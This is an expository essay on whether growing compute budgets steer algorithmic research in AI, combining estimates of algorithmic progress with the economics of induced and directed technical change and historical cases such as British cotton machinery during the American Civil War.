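# Induced innovation in AI: how growing compute budgets steer algorithmic research

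## Compute, algorithmic progress, and three ways one could drive the other

Induced innovation is the hypothesis that a change in the price or supply of an input changes the kind of inventions people make. In the classic case, high wages give inventors a reason to look for machines that do without workers. In artificial intelligence, the input is computing power, or compute. AI developers have used several times more of it every year for well over a decade, and their methods have improved quickly over the same period. According to the hypothesis, these trends are connected because researchers look for methods that make good use of the compute they have or expect to have. Part of what people count as algorithmic progress would then result from growth in hardware and in spending on it, and a forecast that treats algorithmic progress as independent of compute would go wrong once compute growth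 slowed.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵ in 2023. The group found that training compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, and it summarised the recent trend as four- to fivefold a year. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) reports fivefold annual growth for frontier language models since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, while the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year since 2023, and together these give roughly fivefold growth. Experiment compute is the computing power developers use to run trial models that test ideas.

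Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Researchers measure a single advance by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, works through an example with made-up numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026, using improved methods, with 3 × 10²⁵. The scaling curve of the 2025 methods, which relates their performance to training compute, shows that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. The compute-equivalent gain is 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or about 3.3. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, so the 2026 model has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 terms.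 This is ten times the 2025 figure, with a factor of 3 coming from more compute and about 3.3 from better methods.

### Algorithmic progress as a residual

A company can do this calculation because it knows its own scaling curves. Outsiders mostly don't, so they measure algorithmic progress roughly as economists measure productivity. Economists take the growth in a country's output, subtract the part explained by more labour and machinery, and call the remainder productivity growth. Outsiders take the growth in AI capability, subtract the part explained by more training compute, and call the remainder algorithmic progress.

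Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this in a way that is easy to follow. They first combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. They then assumed that the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the capability gained from a given proportional increase in compute, and b is the quality of the methods, so a model with a higher b reaches the same score with less compute. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed models that differ only in compute. They used three families from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), each containing several sizes of model built to one recipe, and got an average k of 0.168. They could then calculate b for any other model from its score and compute. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year.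 Dividing this rise by k gives the equivalent increase in the logarithm of compute. Since exp(0.297 / 0.168) is about 6, the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

The estimate depends heavily on k. Using the LLaMA 2 family alone gives a fall of about 4 times a year, while using LLaMA 3.1 gives about 20, because the less capability one credits to compute, the more one credits to algorithms. The calculation also assumes that better methods raise the line without changing its slope. This means every improvement is scale-independent, with the same compute-equivalent gain at every amount of training compute. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to check for scale-dependent improvements, whose gain changes with training compute and usually grows as compute increases.

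Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) published an older estimate, for some time the standard one, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and the amount of text in its training data. They added a term that makes each parameter and each word of text count for more over time. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year.

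In that formula, algorithmic progress depends only on the calendar date. If larger compute budgets led to some of the better methods, a researcher who fits the formula would still count those gains as algorithmic progress, and so would one who tracks b. Even a large and quite accurately measured residual doesn't reveal its cause. It is also hard to separate the contributions of compute and methods reliably, because both improved together over these years and the data give little basis for dividing the credit. Comparing models within one family is a way around this problem, but only three families had enough data.

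### How fast the residual grows

In February 2026 Anson Ho, the first author of both papers, reviewed the available estimates for Epoch AI. His best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. This supersedes the threefold figure from 2024, but that figure covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ho's new guess also covers post-training, in which developers teach the model to reason, write code and behave as an assistant.

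Other recent estimates vary widely. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a rate near the old figure. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher one. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once some model has reached it. This catch-up rate is high if the first model to reach the capability used compute inefficiently, so it need not conflict with a lower rate at the frontier of efficiency.

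| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%, recalculated on later data) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3× | 2–40× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 1–50× across model families |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catch-up progress including post-training, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | |
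| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | All training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

With training compute growing fivefold a year, Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress implies that effective compute grows about fiftyfold a year, and that better methods supply nearly 60% of this growth on a logarithmic scale. With the old estimate of threefold algorithmic progress a year, their share is about 40%. The ends of Ho's interval give 30% and 70%, so the estimates don't show whether compute or better methods have contributed more.

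One reason for the spread is that AI companies keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to guess it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that outsiders had generally guessed too high for the company's Claude models, most of which took less than 10²⁶ FLOP that year. Overestimating compute makes the residual too small, because analysts credit recent gains to compute that the company never used. The 2024 paper also assumes that all companies have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued, and Ho accepts, that this assumption could badly distort the estimated rate in either direction.

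The rate of algorithmic progress may also have changed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the AI evaluation group METR, examines data that OpenAI published on 13 of its models. In these data, pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Pretraining loss measures how well a raw model compresses text, before any reinforcement learning (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). More compute and better methods both lower the loss, so the sevenfold figure is not itself a rate of algorithmic progress, but any rate fitted to data from before 2026 now looks dated.

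Ho himself finds a tenfold yearly gain hard to reconcile with how the models have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model should be about a million times more efficient. Their architectures differ too little to make this plausible. Ho suspects that scale-dependent improvements explain part of the gap and that better training data explains much of the rest. Most published estimates count gains from data as algorithmic progress because better data also reduces the compute a developer needs.

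Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the role of data directly by training small models on different combinations of public model recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and six years of better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or less than twofold a year, which is far below Ho's best guess. The experiment doesn't rule out the higher figure, because it used tiny models and left out post-training and whatever companies have kept private. But it suggests that a good part of the measured progress is absent at small scale.

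### Adoption, experiment and direction

In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), Matthew Barnett described three possible sources of algorithmic progress. The first is theoretical insight that developers can use immediately. The second is insight that they can use only after hardware has improved enough, because the algorithm performs poorly on small or slow machines. The third is experimentation, since sorting through reasonable ideas may take a great deal of compute. Barnett tentatively preferred the two explanations that involve hardware, partly because they would explain why algorithms and hardware have improved at similar rates in several fields, an observation Robin Hanson discussed in 2013.

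Barnett's list doesn't explain why researchers were looking for one kind of insight rather than another. The economics of induced innovation addresses that question. It helps to distinguish three effects of compute.

The adoption effect is that more compute makes already known methods more useful. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, send each piece of text through only a few of their many sub-networks. In Davidson's illustration, again with invented numbers, this design saves a factor of 1.1 in compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵, without any new invention in between. The company's gain in the earlier example also depends on its compute. Davidson supposes that if it ran its 2026 methods on the 10²⁵ FLOP it had in 2025, the older methods would need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, a gain of 2.5 instead of 3.3.

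The experiment effect is that more compute lets researchers test more ideas, and test them at larger scale. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale, a remark Ho cites in his review for Epoch AI. A laboratory that can run only small trials can't tell such innovations apart from the ideas that hold up, but with ten times the chips it could run larger trials and find out.

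The direction effect is that present or expected compute changes which methods researchers look for. Training runs across very large clusters fail in ways that small runs do not, by running out of memory or becoming numerically unstable. Patel and Han point out that much research on model design has gone into removing such obstacles so that developers could use more compute. A team with eight chips has little reason to work on these problems and would do better to look for ways to get more out of a small model.

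Only the direction effect is induced innovation in the strict sense, because the hypothesis is about which inventions people pursue. The invention already exists under the adoption effect, while under the experiment effect compute speeds up the search, whatever its direction. All three effects can contribute to one method. Researchers may look for it because they expect a bigger cluster, confirm that it works in a trial that only a rich laboratory can afford, and then watch its advantage grow as training runs get larger. The residual combines these effects into a single number.

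The distinction matters most if compute stops growing or grows more slowly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If compute stopped growing, the adoption effect would end almost at once. Scale-dependent methods would keep the advantage they have at the current size of training run, but that advantage would stop increasing. The experiment effect would fade more gradually, because researchers with a constant stock of chips could keep testing ideas at a constant rate. Progress would slow only to the extent that good ideas became harder to find or needed larger trials to test. The outcome also depends on which compute is short, since a company could hold its training runs at one size and give the freed chips to experiments.

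The direction effect might even work the other way. Researchers who no longer expect bigger clusters have less reason to look for methods that need them and more reason to look for methods that save compute, so inventions could continue but be of a different kind. Whitfill and colleagues forecast the effects of a compute slowdown with a model in which investment in compute spills over into algorithmic progress. They note that this assumption excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI software improves at a runaway pace without more hardware. The assumption is reasonable if adoption and experiments account for most of the link between compute and algorithms. If direction accounts for much of it, a slowdown could reduce algorithmic progress by less than such a model implies, provided that good compute-saving methods exist and researchers can turn to them quickly.

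## The economic theory: how the supply of an input steers invention

The direction effect rests on a claim economists have argued over since John Hicks published *The Theory of Wages* in 1932. Hicks wrote that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", meaning invention that uses less of the input that has become more expensive. He thought this explained why so many inventions of the preceding centuries had saved labour, since capital had grown faster than the workforce and made labour relatively expensive.

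A firm that faces higher wages can also buy more of the machines already on sale. Economists call this substitution, and it requires no new invention. Hicks's claim is about machines that nobody has designed yet, which makes it harder to justify and to test.

### Salter's objection and the replies to it

W. E. G. Salter pointed out a gap in this reasoning in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960). A firm wants to reduce its total costs, and a pound saved on machinery is worth as much as a pound saved on wages. When wages rise, a competitive firm adjusts by hiring workers only until the last one brings in no more than he or she costs. It buys machines on the same principle, so after it has adjusted, the last pound spent on either input yields the same output. Higher wages therefore make the firm keener on cost-cutting inventions in general, but don't necessarily lead it to look for labour-saving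 ones in particular.

Charles Kennedy offered a way round this in 1964. He supposed that firms choose from a set of possible improvements, which he called the innovation possibility frontier. At any time, they can get a larger percentage saving in labour only by accepting a smaller one in capital. A firm picks the combination that cuts its unit cost the most, which it finds by weighting each percentage saving by that input's share of total cost.

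Suppose a firm can save a% of its labour and c% of its capital each year as long as a² + c² is no more than 25. If labour makes up 60% of its costs, it cuts its total cost most by saving about 4.2% of labour and 2.8% of capital. If labour's share rises to 80%, the best choice is about 4.9% and 1.2%. The firm still cares only about total cost, as Salter insisted, but it now has a reason to prefer labour-saving inventions.

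In Kennedy's account, invention follows each input's share of spending, and a higher wage can raise or lower labour's share. The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, s, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of machinery and firms cut their ratio of workers to machines by only 5%, s is about 0.5. Firms then spend relatively more on labour, and inventors should try harder to save it. If firms cut the ratio by 15%, s is about 1.5. Relative spending on labour falls, and Kennedy's firms would put more effort into saving capital, the reverse of what Hicks expected. Economists call inputs complements when s is below one and substitutes when it is above one.

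Kennedy assumed the frontier without explaining it. In his account, nobody pays for research, and today's research does not affect what inventors can find tomorrow. William Nordhaus criticised this weakness in 1973.

Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz had meanwhile described a different route from input prices to invention in *A New View of Technological Change* (1969). They argued that an improvement mostly helps the technique it was made for, so a better power loom does little for a hand weaver. Economists had usually modeled technical progress as making every way of producing a good more productive at once, including ways that nobody uses.

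On this view, prices can steer invention even if no one sets out to save a particular input. High wages lead firms to mechanise, and the engineers who work with the machines learn to improve them. If wages later fall back, firms may keep using the machines because hand methods have not improved in the meantime.

### Acemoglu's model

Daron Acemoglu gave the theory its modern form, directed technical change, in papers from 1998 onwards. *Directed Technical Change* (2002) sets out the general version, in which companies pay for research in the hope of profit and choose which input their inventions will make more productive.

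The model has two inputs, Z and L. Each input works with its own kind of machine to make its own good, and buyers combine the two goods. A company that pays to develop a new machine design gets a permanent patent on it and sells the machines at a markup. More designs for an input mean better technology for that input. T is the number of designs for Z divided by the number for L. The formulas below leave out constants, which don't affect how the results change with supply.

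A design earns more if its owner can sell more machines. Producers who have twice as much Z to equip buy twice as many machines. They also buy more machines if their good sells at a higher price, because each machine then brings in more revenue. The value of a design for Z relative to a design for L is therefore

V = P × (Z/L)

where P is the relative price of the Z good, raised to a power greater than one. The term Z/L is the market-size effect, and it draws research toward the abundant input. The term P is the price effect, and it draws research toward the scarce input, because a good made with a scarce input is expensive.

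These effects pull against each other, since more Z means more of the Z good and a lower price for it. Better machines for Z also increase the supply of the Z good, so the price depends on T and Z/L together. Buyers' demand for the two goods gives

P = (T × Z/L)^(−1/s)

where s is the elasticity of substitution between Z and L. It follows from how easily buyers can swap one good for the other. If e is the elasticity between the goods and b is the share of each good's revenue that goes to its input, then s = 1 + b(e − 1), so s and e are always on the same side of one. When s is low, buyers have little use for more of the Z good without more of the L good to go with it, and the price drops steeply. Putting this price into the first formula gives

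V = T^(−1/s) × (Z/L)^((s−1)/s)

Companies move into whichever line of research pays better. Each new design for Z lowers the price of the Z good a little and with it the value of the next design, so they keep moving until research on both inputs pays equally well. If the cost of developing a design stays constant, this happens when V is back at its original level. Holding V constant and solving for T gives the relative technology in the long run:

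T = (Z/L)^(s−1)

The relative reward to Z is its marginal product, meaning the value of what one more unit adds to output, divided by the marginal product of L. An extra unit of Z adds more value when the Z good is expensive and when there are more machine designs for it to work with. The relative reward is therefore P × T, or

W = T^((s−1)/s) × (Z/L)^(−1/s)

The second factor gives the effect of supply alone. If technology stands still, more Z lowers its relative reward. The first factor gives the effect of technology while the inputs stay the same, and with the long-run value of T it equals (Z/L)^((s−1)²/s). Multiplying the two factors gives the long-run reward:

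W = (Z/L)^(s−2)

Relative spending on Z is this reward multiplied by the relative quantity, which gives (Z/L)^(s−1), the same expression as T. So in the long run, companies divide their designs between the inputs in the same proportion as the economy divides its spending on them. This is close to Kennedy's result, but here it follows from companies' search for profit.

### What happens when supply rises tenfold

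The table shows what happens to each quantity when Z/L rises tenfold. All the figures are multiples of the starting value.

| s | Value of a design for Z before research responds | Relative technology, T | Shift toward Z in relative marginal product, at given inputs | Reward to Z if technology stands still | Reward to Z after research responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 0.01 | 0.032 |
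| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 4.0 | 32 | 7.9 | 0.40 | 3.2 |

With s at 1.5, the tenfold larger market outweighs the lower price. P falls to 0.22, so a design for Z is worth 10 × 0.22 = 2.2 times as much as before. Companies develop designs for Z until relative technology has risen 3.2-fold. With s at 0.5, the price falls by more than the market grows. P falls to 0.01, so a design for Z is worth only a tenth of what it was. Companies turn to designs for L, and relative technology for Z falls to 0.32.

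When s = 0.5, this technology raises the marginal product of Z 3.2-fold relative to that of L at given inputs, even though the result looks unfavorable to Z. This happens because the inputs are complements. For example, a workshop with crates of nuts but very little steel for bolts gains nothing from a better way of making nuts. If it can make two bolts from the steel that used to make one, it can use twice as many nuts, and the nuts in the crates become more valuable.

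An invention augments an input if it has the same effect as having more of that input. It is biased toward an input if it raises that input's marginal product relative to the other's. An invention that augments Z is biased toward Z when s is above 1, but when s is below 1, an invention that augments L is biased toward Z. The exponent (s−1)²/s is never negative, so in this model a larger supply of Z never biases technology toward L. At s = 1 the exponent is zero, and a larger supply of Z doesn't bias technology toward either input.

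Hicks was therefore right only about inputs that are complements, where inventors work on saving the scarce and expensive one. If the inputs are substitutes, inventors work on the cheap and abundant one instead. In AI, compute has become the abundant input, so the prediction depends on how easily compute can replace whatever remains scarce.

When s exceeds 2, technology responds strongly enough to reverse the usual effect of supply on price, so Z's price ends up higher than before even though Z is ten times more abundant. Acemoglu calls this strong induced bias and used it to explain American wages. The supply of college graduates grew quickly from the 1970s, and their pay later rose relative to that of other workers. He argued that the larger number of graduates had made it profitable to develop technology for them to use.

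The 2002 paper also considers a version in which earlier designs for an input make the next ones for the same input easier to find. The strength of this effect is d, which lies between zero and one. T becomes (Z/L)^((s−1)/(1−ds)), and the relative reward to Z rises with its supply once s exceeds 2 − d. With s at 1.5 and d at 0.5, a tenfold increase in Z/L raises relative technology a hundredfold, compared with 3.2-fold without the effect, and leaves the relative reward unchanged. If ds is greater than one, the balance between the two lines of research is unstable and one eventually dominates. This resembles the local progress that Atkinson and Stiglitz described, where a lead in one technique tends to grow.

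### When scarcity speeds up invention

These formulas describe how invention divides between two inputs, but not whether scarcity of an input increases invention overall. John Habakkuk claimed in 1962 that labor scarcity did, at least in the nineteenth-century United States, where cheap land drew workers into farming and manufacturers had to pay high wages. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, looked for the conditions under which this would be true.

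Whether scarce labour encourages technological advances depends on whether those advances raise or lower the marginal product of labour. Acemoglu calls technology strongly labour saving if an advance lowers it, and strongly labour complementary if an advance raises it. Scarce labour encourages labour-saving advances and discourages complementary ones.

Suppose a farm has 100 fields and each worker can harvest one field before the grain spoils. With 100 workers, a mechanical harvester is worth nothing to the farmer, because the workers already bring in the whole crop. With 50 workers, it is worth the grain from the 50 fields that would otherwise go unharvested. A better scythe that gets 10% more grain from each field the workers harvest adds ten fields' worth of grain with 100 workers, but only five with 50. A shortage of workers therefore makes the harvester more valuable to invent and the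 scythe less valuable.

The labour-saving case can arise in plausible settings, but many standard macroeconomic models rule it out, according to *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* In those models, better technology makes an extra worker more valuable, as the scythe does, so a shortage of labour can only reduce the incentive to innovate. Habakkuk's history is hard to use as a test because American interest rates were also high, which made machines expensive, and American and British inventors differed in many ways besides the wages around them.

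### Cotton machinery in the American Civil War

A good test needs a change in supply or price that inventors didn't cause. Otherwise the input may have become plentiful because earlier inventions had made it useful. The test also needs a record of inventions sorted by the input they help, because a count of all inventions would miss a shift from one kind to another.

Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, found both in the British cotton industry. In 1860 Britain bought 77% of its raw cotton from the United States and 17% from India. After the Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports, and British mills had to turn to Indian cotton. India's share of imports rose to 34% in 1861 and 74% in 1862. British inventors had nothing to do with the war, and its scale surprised people at the time.

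Indian cotton was hard to use. Its seeds were small and clung to the fibre, and the saw gins built for American cotton tended to cut up the fibres as they pulled out the seeds. The plants were leafier, and middlemen added dirt or salt water to increase the weight. The problems arose mainly at the start of the process, in the machines that removed seeds, opened up the compressed cotton and cleaned it.

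Hanlon measured the direction of invention using the British Patent Office's classification, which sorted every patent by type of technology. Of these types, 22 covered machines for preparing and spinning cotton, and three of the 22 dealt with the problems of Indian cotton: gins, openers and scutchers (which loosen and beat the raw cotton), and the parts of carding machines that remove dirt. Before the war, these three accounted for about 4–6% of patents across the 22 types. Their share rose above 15% during the war, peaking in 1863, and was back at 6% by 1867.

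Patents in these three types roughly tripled relative to the other 19. To check whether this was chance, Hanlon repeated the calculation for each of the 1,540 ways of choosing three types out of 22, and almost no other choice gave so large an increase. Under a much more conservative test, the probability of such a result by chance is about 4%. Patents for preparing and spinning as a whole also rose during the war, while patents for weaving and for technologies outside textiles didn't. So at least some of the new work on Indian cotton was in addition to what inventors were already doing.

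Other records support the patent count, which can include worthless patents. Patent holders had to pay a substantial fee after three years to keep their rights, and fewer than one in five did. These renewed patents also increased sharply in the three types, though there are fewer of them, so the result is less certain. The machine maker Dobson & Barlow had sold no gins before the war, then went through four designs in about four years. It also received 53 orders to alter at least 1,085 existing carding machines. Changes to existing machines came first, and patents for gins, which were often wholly new machines, peaked a year or two later.

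Hanlon estimates that mills wasted 22% of the Indian cotton they used in 1862 and 15.5–17.9% by 1866–1868. The estimates depend on the assumption that the switch to Indian cotton caused the whole increase in waste at the start of the war. Waste from other cotton changed little.

The war also allowed a test of strong induced bias. As imports of Indian cotton surged, its price fell relative to that of American cotton. The relative price recovered from October 1862 and stayed at or above its pre-war level into the 1870s, even though Indian cotton was still far more plentiful than before the war. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton, which British inventors had mostly ignored because the quantities were small, also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but their relative prices generally stayed low.

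Acemoglu's model predicts this return to the old relative price if s was about 2. Douglas Irwin had earlier estimated s at 1.96 for Indian and American cotton. Hanlon's own estimates are imprecise but above 5.5, so the match between the model and the observed price may be partly luck.

The evidence on patents is stronger than that on prices. Prices began to recover only 18 months into the war, before patents for gins had peaked. Hanlon replies that many of the simpler improvements already existed by then, and that merchants, who could store cotton for up to a year, would have anticipated the rest. That is possible, but it makes the recovery harder to attribute to the machines.

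Hanlon also can't exclude learning by doing. Engineers who suddenly had to build and repair machines for Indian cotton would have found ways to improve them even if they had never compared the profits from different lines of research. In both explanations, a change in supply steers invention, but the timing differs because profit-seeking companies can act on an expected change, while engineers who learn by doing must first work with the new input. Expectations did play some part in the cotton case. By 1862 *The Economist* was telling readers that Southern cotton might be scarcer and costlier "perhaps for ever", and someone who believed this had more reason to pay for a new machine than someone who expected a short war.

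### How strongly inventors respond

Medicines give clearer evidence on the market-size effect and on expectations. A successful drug creates its own market, so a simple comparison of sales with new drugs would prove little. Acemoglu and Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), avoided this problem by using the ageing of the American baby boom, which drug companies had not caused. They held fixed how much people of each age used each category of drug, then calculated how shifts in population and income alone would have changed each category's potential market. Over about 30 years, the markets for drugs taken mainly by the young shrank and those for drugs taken in middle age grew. They used approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration to track which categories the new drugs went to.

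A 1% larger potential market led to about 4% more new drugs, excluding generics. For drugs with an active ingredient new to the American market, the increase was 4–6%. In another data source, Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1% increase in the potential market went with an increase of about 4% in actual sales, which helps explain why the effects on new drugs are so large. Innovation therefore grew roughly in proportion to actual sales, as their theory predicts.

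The timing suggests that companies looked ahead. A drug takes about 10 to 15 years to go from research to approval, yet new drugs arrived when their markets grew, and drugs with new ingredients also responded to the market expected five years later. Acemoglu and Linn conclude that research responded 10 to 20 years before the market changed. But demographic change is unusually easy to predict, and few inventors can predict the supply of an input as well.

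Later work found a much weaker response. In *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015) used worldwide sales data for 1997–2007, whereas Acemoglu and Linn had relied mainly on American data. They isolated the part of market size due to national income and deaths from the relevant diseases, and found that a 10% larger market brought only about 2.5% more new drugs. If that held over a large range, a market ten times the size would attract fewer than twice as many new drugs.

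Dubois and colleagues suggest that competition among more drugs in a larger market may erode profits, or that each further drug may cost more to find because companies have already used the best ideas. Higher profit margins in the United States could also explain some of the difference from earlier studies. This work still finds an effect in the same direction, but its size is uncertain by a factor of about four. Acemoglu's simple formulas assume that research on an input never gets harder. If it does, relative technology will change less than they predict.

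Energy is the standard case for the price effect. When its price rises, inventors should look for ways to use less of it or get it from another source. Air conditioners are a good example because one can see what their designers were trying to improve. Acemoglu and Linn cite Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999), who studied the models Sears sold. The typical model became much cheaper but hardly more efficient between 1960 and 1980. Between 1980 and 1990, after energy prices had risen, it became much more efficient while its cost barely changed.

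*Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) uses the energy crises of the 1970s to measure how patenting responds to energy prices. Inventors had little control over the price jumps. Popp measured the direction of invention by dividing the number of patent applications in each energy technology by all applications in the same year, which removes changes that affect patenting in every field. He also used citations between patents to estimate how useful the existing knowledge in each field was to later inventors. Both energy prices and the quality of existing knowledge had a strong positive effect on innovation.

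The price effect is modest. Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, reports that a 10% rise in energy prices eventually raises energy patenting by about 3.5%, with more than half of the response coming within five years. At that rate, doubling the price would raise patenting by a little under 30%. Patenting rose much more in some fields, such as solar energy, which went from 10 patents in 1972 to 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. Price alone is unlikely to explain that jump, since federal research spending tended to rise along with energy prices, and the statistical model has to separate the two. Other fields followed different needs. Popp (1999), in a draft of *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, notes that fuel cells became attractive in the 1980s because electric utilities had built too many large power stations and wanted smaller units.

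Patenting in most of these technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns within each field. Later patents were less likely to be cited, which suggests that inventors had less useful knowledge to build on as they used up the better opportunities. A high price can therefore increase invention at first, but the increase can fade while the price is still high.

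Treating technology as a function of the date can easily hide all this. A study of American industry from 1958 to 1974, when energy was mostly cheap, concluded that technical change increased energy use. Studies that included later years concluded that it reduced energy use. When Popp replaced his measure of knowledge with a time trend, higher energy prices even appeared to reduce energy innovation. The date-based formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to language models carries the same risk.

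Popp estimates that in 13 energy-intensive industries, induced inventions accounted for about a third of the fall in energy use after a price rise. The other two thirds came from substitution, as firms changed the mix of inputs they could already use. Studies that include only a time trend for technology combine the two into a single price effect.

The number of inventions can fall while their direction changes. Until 1990, American law made most new coal-fired power stations install scrubbers that removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke. Operators gained nothing by removing more, and inventors concentrated on making scrubbers cheaper to run. The Clean Air Act of 1990 introduced tradable permits, so every further tonne removed was worth money. Popp found fewer scrubber patents after the change, but the new patents improved the rate of removal. In 1995, power stations installed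 11 new scrubbers that removed at least 95%.

Acemoglu's model lets companies move research from one input to the other whenever that is profitable, but researchers may not be able to switch so easily. Dugoua and Gerarden (2023), in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, traced individual inventors of electricity technologies as natural gas prices changed. They estimate that a rise in the gas price equal to the social cost of carbon, the damage its emissions do, would increase clean patenting by about a third over the medium term. Very few inventors held patents on both clean technologies and dirty ones such as gas turbines, so the increase would have to come mostly from people who already work on clean energy or are new to patenting. How fast a field can change direction therefore depends on how quickly it can recruit and train people, even when the profitable direction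 is clear.

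## Which algorithms are worth looking for at a given compute budget

AI development has more inputs than the two in Acemoglu's model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) includes human researchers, training compute, experiment compute, data, and inference compute, which is the computing power that runs finished models, in this case to help with research. Memory also matters, because a model has to fit on the chips that train it.

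Some methods take little training to test but need many chips. ZeRO, a technique from 2020, is one example. It splits a model's working data across many chips so no single chip has to hold it all. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that ZeRO's developers used hardware capable of 50,000 trillion operations per second, nearly 600 times the capacity used for the original paper on the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. A research group can therefore have enough compute for one line of work but too little for another.

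Acemoglu's prediction depends on how easily compute can replace the scarce input, and nobody knows how easily it can if that input is researchers. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that estimates of the elasticity of substitution between experiment compute and research labour range from zero to above one.

AI research can also be directed toward methods that work well at a particular size of training run. Atkinson and Stiglitz are a better guide to this kind of direction than Acemoglu, because a method designed for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP may do little for someone whose budget is 10¹⁹ FLOP.

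### Who chooses, and what a discovery is worth to them

AI companies mostly use their methods themselves, whereas Acemoglu's inventors sell their machines to others. A discovery that halves the compute needed for a given result is worth as much to a company as doubling the compute in its training run. It is therefore worth more to a company with a larger budget, which is a market-size effect with the company's own compute as the market.

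How much of the gain from a new algorithm a company keeps depends on secrecy and imitation. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attributed differences in benchmark scores to training compute, progress shared by all developers, each developer's own methods, and factors specific to each model. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold over the period, so much of what companies learn reaches their competitors. Private methods still mattered, especially for smaller models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance.

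That last figure may be too high. The calculation assumes that a better method multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale. If large models gain more from a method than small ones, the calculation counts part of the method's benefit as a benefit of compute.

Imitation may also affect which methods a company prefers. A scale-independent method helps a small competitor as much, in proportion, as it helps the company that found it. A method that helps only in very large training runs is useless to competitors without a large cluster, so the company loses less if it leaks. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that some innovations may not spread because they suit only one firm's combination of models and hardware. Economic models of AI usually leave out these effects. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI and the wider economy, has a single planner make all the investment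 decisions, though users can switch on an option in which the planner undervalues the benefits of research.

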